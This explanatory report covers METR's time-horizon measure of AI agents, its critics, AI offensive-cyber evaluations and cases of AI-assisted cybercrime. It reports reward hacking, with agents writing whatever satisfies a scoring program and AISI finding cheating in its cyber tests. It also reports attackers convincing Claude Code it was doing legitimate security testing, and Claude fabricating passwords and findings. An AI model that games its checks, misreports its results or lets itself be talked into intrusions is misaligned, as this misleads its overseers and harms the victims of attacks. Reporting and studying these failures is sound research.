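2. **Time people on them.** Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours of work in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.
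3. **Run the models.** Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, success meant reaching a threshold set by human performance.
4. **Fit a curve** of the chance of success against the logarithm of task length, separately for each model.
5. **Read off the length** at which the curve crosses 50%.

These examples give an idea of the range:

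| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Say which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster |

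The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the task's human time, h the model's 50% horizon and β the slope. σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores, and the formula has the same form as theirs, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The difference is that Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from how models score, while METR takes it from a stopwatch. That gives the scale a unit that anyone can understand, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In the first set of tasks they mostly were. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

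### A worked example

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks lasting 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). These two points determine the curve of success rate against task length.

At 50% the odds of success are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. The longer length is 289/27, or 10.7, times the shorter, which is 3.42 doublings. The slope per doubling is therefore ln(4)/3.42, or 0.405. Since e^(−0.405) is about 0.67, each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The same slope gives the length for any other success rate:

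| Chance of success | Odds | Implied task length |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.9 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 52 hours |

The 99% figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement, and nobody should rely on its alarming implication that a model that can do half a day's work half the time is reliable only for tasks of seven seconds. The figure depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If the 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, the implied 99% length would be 67 seconds, ten times as long. It also depends on the curve's shape far from the middle, which METR chose for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems and warns that the curve is descriptive and not based on a theory of how a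 model's reasoning breaks down. It also tries a curve on which success falls by a fixed proportion with every extra minute. Drawn through Opus 4.5's 50% point, that curve puts the 99% length at about four minutes. It fits this model badly in the middle, where it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27, but the existing data can hardly show which curve is right near 99%.

Even a few faulty tasks would also prevent a model from reaching a 99% success rate at any task length. Kwa and colleagues declined to give horizons even at 95%, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

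### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR has revised its measurements twice since the first paper. In January 2026 it replaced the original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and increases the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also switched to different software for running the models. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth. The table lists the three sets of figures separately, with 95% intervals in brackets where available. Most of the last column comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which rounded METR's figures a month after the correction.

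| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 | TH1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 s | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 s | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | | | about 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | |
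| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1.1–4.7 h) | 3 h 34 min (2–8 h) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1.8–21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2.8–12 h) | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | | | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | about 12 h (5–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | | | at least 16 h (8.5–55 h) |

Differences across a row reflect changes in measurement, so models can be compared only within a column. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between August 2025 and January 2026 because METR had changed the tasks, not because the model had improved. If we ignore such shifts, the horizon rose from two seconds to 16 hours in a little over seven years, a factor of 28,800. That is nearly 15 doublings, or roughly one every six months.

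The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to set the upper end of its interval. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Mythos Preview came even closer to the limit of what the suite can measure. Some readers took its result as a sign of sudden acceleration, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

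Kwa and colleagues also read samples of unsuccessful runs to see why models failed. In 12 of 31 sampled failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. o1 did this in only 2 of 32, although its failures were on harder tasks. o1 gave up early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4.

### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The slope gave the doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this figure more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every model's horizon too long but would change the ratio between an early model's horizon and a late one's much less.

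With the models released since then, the answer depends a good deal on the starting date:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the first TH1.1 figure borrows their old estimates.

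The widely circulated figure of 89 days has the weakest support of the three, because it rests on about two years of releases and METR gives no interval for it. The new tasks also account for part of the fall from 109 days, since they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change of suite raises the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to about 17-fold. But the doubling time gets shorter with later starting dates on both suites, so the new tasks cannot fully explain the faster growth.

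The measured doubling time also depends on the benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates caused the difference. The engineers estimated times for someone who already knew the code, and such a person may do the easy repairs far faster than a contractor would. That would make early models' horizons look too short and the later growth look too fast.

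### Tidy tasks and hired testers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He starts his criticism of the tasks with shortcomings that METR itself listed: software scores every task, nobody else is involved, few tasks punish a single mistake, and the environment doesn't change while the model works. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model they tested succeeded even 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

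METR responds that models improved at a similar rate on the messier half of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but saw no sign of a plateau on either. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it does little to support the specific horizon lengths, which METR does not really defend. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, and that models' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of letting software check it. Even the messier half consisted of tasks that software could score, so the similar trend there does not show whether models are improving as quickly at work that software can't score.

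Witkin considers the human times a worse problem. METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, and he calculates that a typical HCAST task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work earned more, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. He also estimates that about a third of the HCAST task groups he could trace had solutions on the public internet, where models may have learned them. In the new suite, METR still timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

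Overestimated task times distort the doubling time only if the proportional error changes with the length of the task. If METR's testers took three times as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would not change. Suppose instead that the times are accurate for one-minute tasks and three times too long for eight-hour ones. Then a climb from one minute to eight hours, which looks like 8.9 doublings, is really 7.3. Even this large bias would lengthen the doubling time only from 207 days to about 250, or from about seven months to a little over eight.

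The length itself is much less certain. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If that ratio held generally, an employee who knows the code would finish an "eight-hour" task in about 27 to 96 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to interpret task lengths as the time a new employee or a freelancer would need.

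### The 50% bar, and minutes as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR put into its tasks but thought the premise flawed. He objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes an expert, and to judging a model by the tasks it gets right only half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from an assistant.

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes the horizons four to six times shorter in Kwa and colleagues' data, but they still double every 204 days. METR expects the same pattern at higher success rates, though it has not measured them. The 50% and 80% horizons do not always rise together from one model to the next. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models, even though its 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded. For someone who needs reliable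 work, the release was a smaller advance than it would appear from the 50% horizon alone.

A 50% success rate also tends to reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others, rather than even odds on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, whereas independent runs would have agreed about 60% of the time. A user who learns which tasks a model can do, and gives it only those, will therefore see far fewer than half fail. Repeated runs are also less informative, because a second attempt usually has the same result as the first.

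Marcus's other objection, about using human time to measure difficulty, is harder to dismiss. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which is largely favorable to METR's method, notes that some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for models, while models quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. Such tasks are scarce in METR's suite. Outside that suite, the link between human time and difficulty can be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where the correlation was low. METR has found exponential trends in several other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, so a horizon means little unless the kind of task is specified.

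### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether a given jump on METR's scale means the same thing everywhere. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced that assumption with a flexible function f, shared by all the models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

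Here α is the model's ability. In METR's approach, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimate its shape from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks.

The fitted line was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes three minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of fitting, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the task groups and predicted the results for those groups from the rest. Their versions of the fit did better than a refined form of METR's on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15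 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon fell outside METR's published 95% interval.

Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the growth itself, since release dates play no part in the fitting. They also plotted the models' abilities, α, directly. Once rescaled, these almost coincided with METR's original horizons and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore have been a good record of rising ability, although its labels between 2 and 30 minutes should not be taken too literally.

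Their more serious warning is that nobody has reason to assume the straight part of the line continues to tasks of a hundred or a thousand hours. If difficulty again rises more slowly with length for those tasks, time horizons will shoot up without much change in the models, and if it rises faster, progress will seem to stall.

### Cheating at the top of the scale

Reward hacking also affects tests of agents. An agent may, for instance, find the scoring program and write whatever satisfies it. METR uses software to search its runs for such cheating, and people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. These decisions hardly matter when few runs are in doubt, but they made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

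The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so the larger figure is nine times the length of any task tested, and METR did not consider the estimates robust. The lower figure is more sensible for most purposes, because someone who asks for a working program has no use for one that only passes the test by cheating. It may be too low, though, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

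Even without cheating, one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a leading model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks were in the length range that determined those horizons. Most of the 14 were machine learning problems or security contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AI companies train their models on these skills whether or not they care about METR's chart, so measured horizons could grow faster than abilities in fields that get less attention. Cybersecurity now has separate time-horizon series.

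### The longer tasks of November 2026

Raising the ceiling required longer tasks, since most of those in the original series took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's evidence on the skills that matter most for speeding up AI research. The new suite, TH2, contains tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. On the tasks that software can check, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which falls between January's estimates of 89 and 131 days.

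Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might pass without having the skill, and there is no quick way to check either.

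The models have improved at this too. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful in practice, so the bar was presumably lower than practical usefulness. The ratings have no unit, so two ratings a year apart cannot give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

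TH2 answers part of Witkin's criticism, because METR now tests some of the judgement that its first suite left out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. METR's older measure is precise and keeps rising, but it covers only work that a program can mark, while TH2 covers more of what researchers do but depends on the opinions of a few experts. The disagreement over which measure to believe recurs in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and in the figures that companies have begun to publish on their own employees' tasks. Naam compares those company figures with METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

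## 2023 to 2026: how well models hack in tests

A program can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, because a model either gains access to a system or fails to. Developers can therefore train models on hacking tasks by reinforcement learning, and researchers can measure hacking ability with time horizons. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag problems, in which a player must find a piece of text hidden in a system.

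### The first academic results

In early 2024, Fang and colleagues reported that agents built on GPT-4 could break into small practice websites without knowing the sites' vulnerabilities beforehand. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that such agents did far worse without reference documents or detailed instructions.

The team's next study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang and colleagues, 2024), moved to real software, using 15 flaws that were already public but that system owners might not yet have repaired. A GPT-4 agent given tools and the official description of each flaw exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5, the open-source models and the commercial scanning programs in the comparison exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

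The description showed the agent what to attack. Without it, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw in 15, and Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The 87% rate is still relevant to real attacks, because attackers also read published descriptions and many organisations are slow to install fixes. But with only 15 flaws tested, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 60% to 98%. The researchers also chose only flaws they could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software, and public flaws often have write-ups that an agent could find or may have been trained on.

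### Contests and bug hunts

*Cybench* (2024) gave researchers a common test of 40 capture-the-flag problems from four competitions, each listed with the fastest human team's time. The best models of 2024 solved only problems that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest problem had taken almost 25 hours. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research entered AI agents in live contests, where they had a 50% success rate on problems that took the best human teams about 78 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The two figures come from different contests and the times were measured differently, so they are evidence of a large improvement but don't show its size. Cybench's problems are also public, and *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security testing company Irregular, warns that models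 may have seen them in training. Irregular keeps its own problems private for that reason.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested how well automated systems could find software flaws, a task GPT-4 had done very badly. In the 2025 final, seven systems examined widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted faults. Together they found 77% of the planted faults and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, according to the ACTION AI Institute, whose researchers helped to build one of the finalists. Any single system may have found far fewer. The systems were built to defend software, and breaking in takes more than finding a fault.

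The security company XBOW's automated hacking system, tested on real products, reached the top of the American ranking on HackerOne in 2025. HackerOne is a site where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and its ranking favours a program that can examine many products at once, even if each flaw it finds is fairly simple. XBOW later compared how well Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 find flaws. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

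Models were much weaker in 2025 at combining the steps of an attack. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits* describes ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, all with known flaws, in which the model had to get in, move between machines and copy data out. Without help, no model could complete an attack on any of the networks, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied out even one file. Models could succeed with Incalmo, a toolkit that turned their general instructions into detailed commands. But its developers had built parts of it for these networks, so they had supplied some of the skill themselves.

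### A time horizon for hacking

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking problems. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, which had been doubling about every five months. He later agreed with a reader that his human times were hard to compare with METR's. He had based his other estimates on times from Cybench, which records the fastest team in a contest, and this may have made the horizons too short. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, added that each model had only one attempt in the earlier study.

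His work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, which published a larger study in 2026. It has 291 tasks and draws on a study of ten professional security practitioners, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

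The longer of these two doubling times depends heavily on GPT-2. Going from 30 seconds to three hours takes about 8.5 doublings, which over seven years is one every 9.9 months. METR put GPT-2's horizon on its own tasks at two seconds. If its hacking horizon were also two seconds, there would have been 12.4 doublings, one every 6.8 months. The estimate since 2024 doesn't depend on GPT-2, and it is close to Peters's earlier five months. Estimates of the horizons themselves agree much less closely. Projecting the newer trend back to June 2025 gives roughly an hour for the best models, about ten times what Peters had measured at the time.

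The horizon also depends on how much computation the testers allow. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That is a gain of 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An agent uses tokens for its reasoning, its commands and all the output it reads. If it reaches the limit, the run counts as a failure even if the model was close to finishing. This happens mostly on long tasks, so a higher limit lets the model complete more of them and moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

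Some of that gain may have come from giving the model a second try. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. Such reruns can only raise a score, whatever the token limit. The effect is probably modest, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at a task usually end the same way.

Lyptus took the result as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. The result certainly suggests that the three-hour horizon is too short. But the estimated doubling time would be too long only if newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which British government testers have found they do.

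### The British series

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, tests leading models, often before their release. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level task until April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of such tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

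AISI also measures time horizons on a set of short, self-contained tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, a stricter standard than the 50% that Lyptus used, so the two groups' doubling times can be compared, but not their horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

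AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens. It chose a low limit to compare old and new models on equal terms, and it accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. It found that recent models benefit more from a larger budget than older ones do, so the limit probably hides some of the acceleration.

AISI's estimates changed quickly:

| Date of estimate | Doubling time of the 80% horizon | Growth per year |
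|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| May 2026 | no new figure: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above both trends | |

The February estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI did not know whether the next two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, and it could not determine this with its tasks.

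Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Both models were well above the trend, but nobody can say by how much because, as with METR's suite, hardly any tasks were hard enough to show where they begin to fail. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may be due to cheating.

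### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A capture-the-flag problem usually tests one skill, whereas an intruder must carry out many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on the short tasks.

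| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | | 3 of 10 |

These results all date from April and May 2026, about a year after Anthropic's models needed a special toolkit for a much shorter chain of steps. The differences between the lower rows are less certain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 at first succeeded in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

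A modest gain in reliability could also explain the rise from three completions to six. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can get stuck on one for the rest of the run. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office computers, so its failure doesn't show whether it could attack industrial machinery.

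AISI warned that in both ranges the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The results therefore show that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network, but AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone do not measure what the same models can do for defenders.

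AISI reported that by mid-2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by four to seven months on its tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Users can run these models on their own computers, so the developer can't monitor what they do with them.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it wrote that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It gave Astra that rating at the start of September, about seven months after launching GPT-5.3-Codex.

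A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Seven months is a poor measure of speed, because the company both wrote the thresholds and judged the results, and it applied the High level as a precaution. The tests behind the Critical rating do have some outside support. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws in widely used software that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed.

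The version sold to customers is harder to misuse than the one testers see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that when the company tested attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates a company doing secret commercial research, with separate office, management and research networks and many modern protections. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find, and it told the models only their goal. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

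| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range had taken five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the two models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. As with other pass-or-fail scores, a jump from no successes to success every time does not necessarily mean that skill rose as suddenly. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or computation.

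A configuration mistake also made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start, though the models still had no passwords, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and no security team was on watch. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results, in a post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

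Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that many real company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some of them without help.

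## 2025 to 2026: cybercrime carried out largely by AI

By the time AISI tested models on Zero Energy, criminals and spies had been using language models in real intrusions for more than a year. These cases are harder to judge than tests. Victims rarely publish what happened, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies that catch people misusing their products and from security companies that sell protection. Both see evidence that outsiders can't, but both have a commercial interest in how the incidents are portrayed.

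### Degrees of autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for widely different degrees of AI involvement in cybercrime. At the lowest degree, a criminal asks a chatbot for a convincing email or a piece of malware and then carries out the intrusion themselves. At the middle degree, an AI agent does most of the steps, such as scanning the network, trying passwords and sorting the stolen files, while a person sets the target and approves the key steps. At the highest degree, a person starts the system, and it goes from target to intrusion without further help.

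Google's threat report of 16 November 2026 also treats autonomy as a scale. Help from a chatbot is at the bottom, and frameworks, programs that coordinate several agents through the stages of an attack, are higher up. Google expects criminals' operations to keep moving up this scale, "approaching fully agentic intrusions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. It expects sophisticated, fully agentic attacks within three to six months, so the top of its scale requires skill as well as independence. An unattended program that breaks into badly maintained websites would reach the highest of the three degrees above, but not the top of Google's scale.

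Most of the criminal use that Anthropic has analysed was at the lowest degree of AI involvement. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. These figures may not hold for criminals in general, because Anthropic could study only people it had caught and picked cases with enough detail to assess.

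### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched for ways in, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It also helped decide which files to steal, worked out ransom demands from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal gave the agent standing instructions, directed the campaign and threatened to publish the data.

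This was the middle degree of autonomy, and it was plainly cybercrime because it involved stolen data and threats. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account because the company did not name the victims. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, the same threat report included a case at the lowest degree, in which people with little technical skill used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200.

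That same month, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, a seemingly more advanced program that was in fact a prototype by researchers at New York University. PromptLock used a language model to write its own scripts for searching, copying and encrypting a victim's files. It had no actual victims, but it showed that such ransomware could work. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, identified real malware that used language models while running, though it described the technique as "still nascent".

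### GTG-1002 and the figure of 80–90%

Anthropic published its best-known case in November 2025. It reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, which included looking for valuable systems, finding and exploiting flaws, and gathering passwords. According to the report, people chose the targets, convinced the model that it was doing legitimate security testing, and made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to go from scanning a system to attacking it.

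Anthropic acknowledged that Claude also made things up. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers were getting models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. Others complained that Anthropic had released none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders could look for in their records. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. TechRadar's article, by an executive at the software company GitLab, still gives the uncorrected figure.

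These doubts are more about how much the AI contributed than whether the campaign took place. The percentage also depends on what is counted. Suppose an intrusion takes 1,000 commands, and an agent issues 995 of them while a person makes five decisions about whom to attack, when to break in and what to take. Measured by commands, the agent did 99.5% of the work, even though the person made all the important decisions. Anthropic did not publish the records needed to reproduce its estimate, so "80–90%" is best read as "most of the steps".

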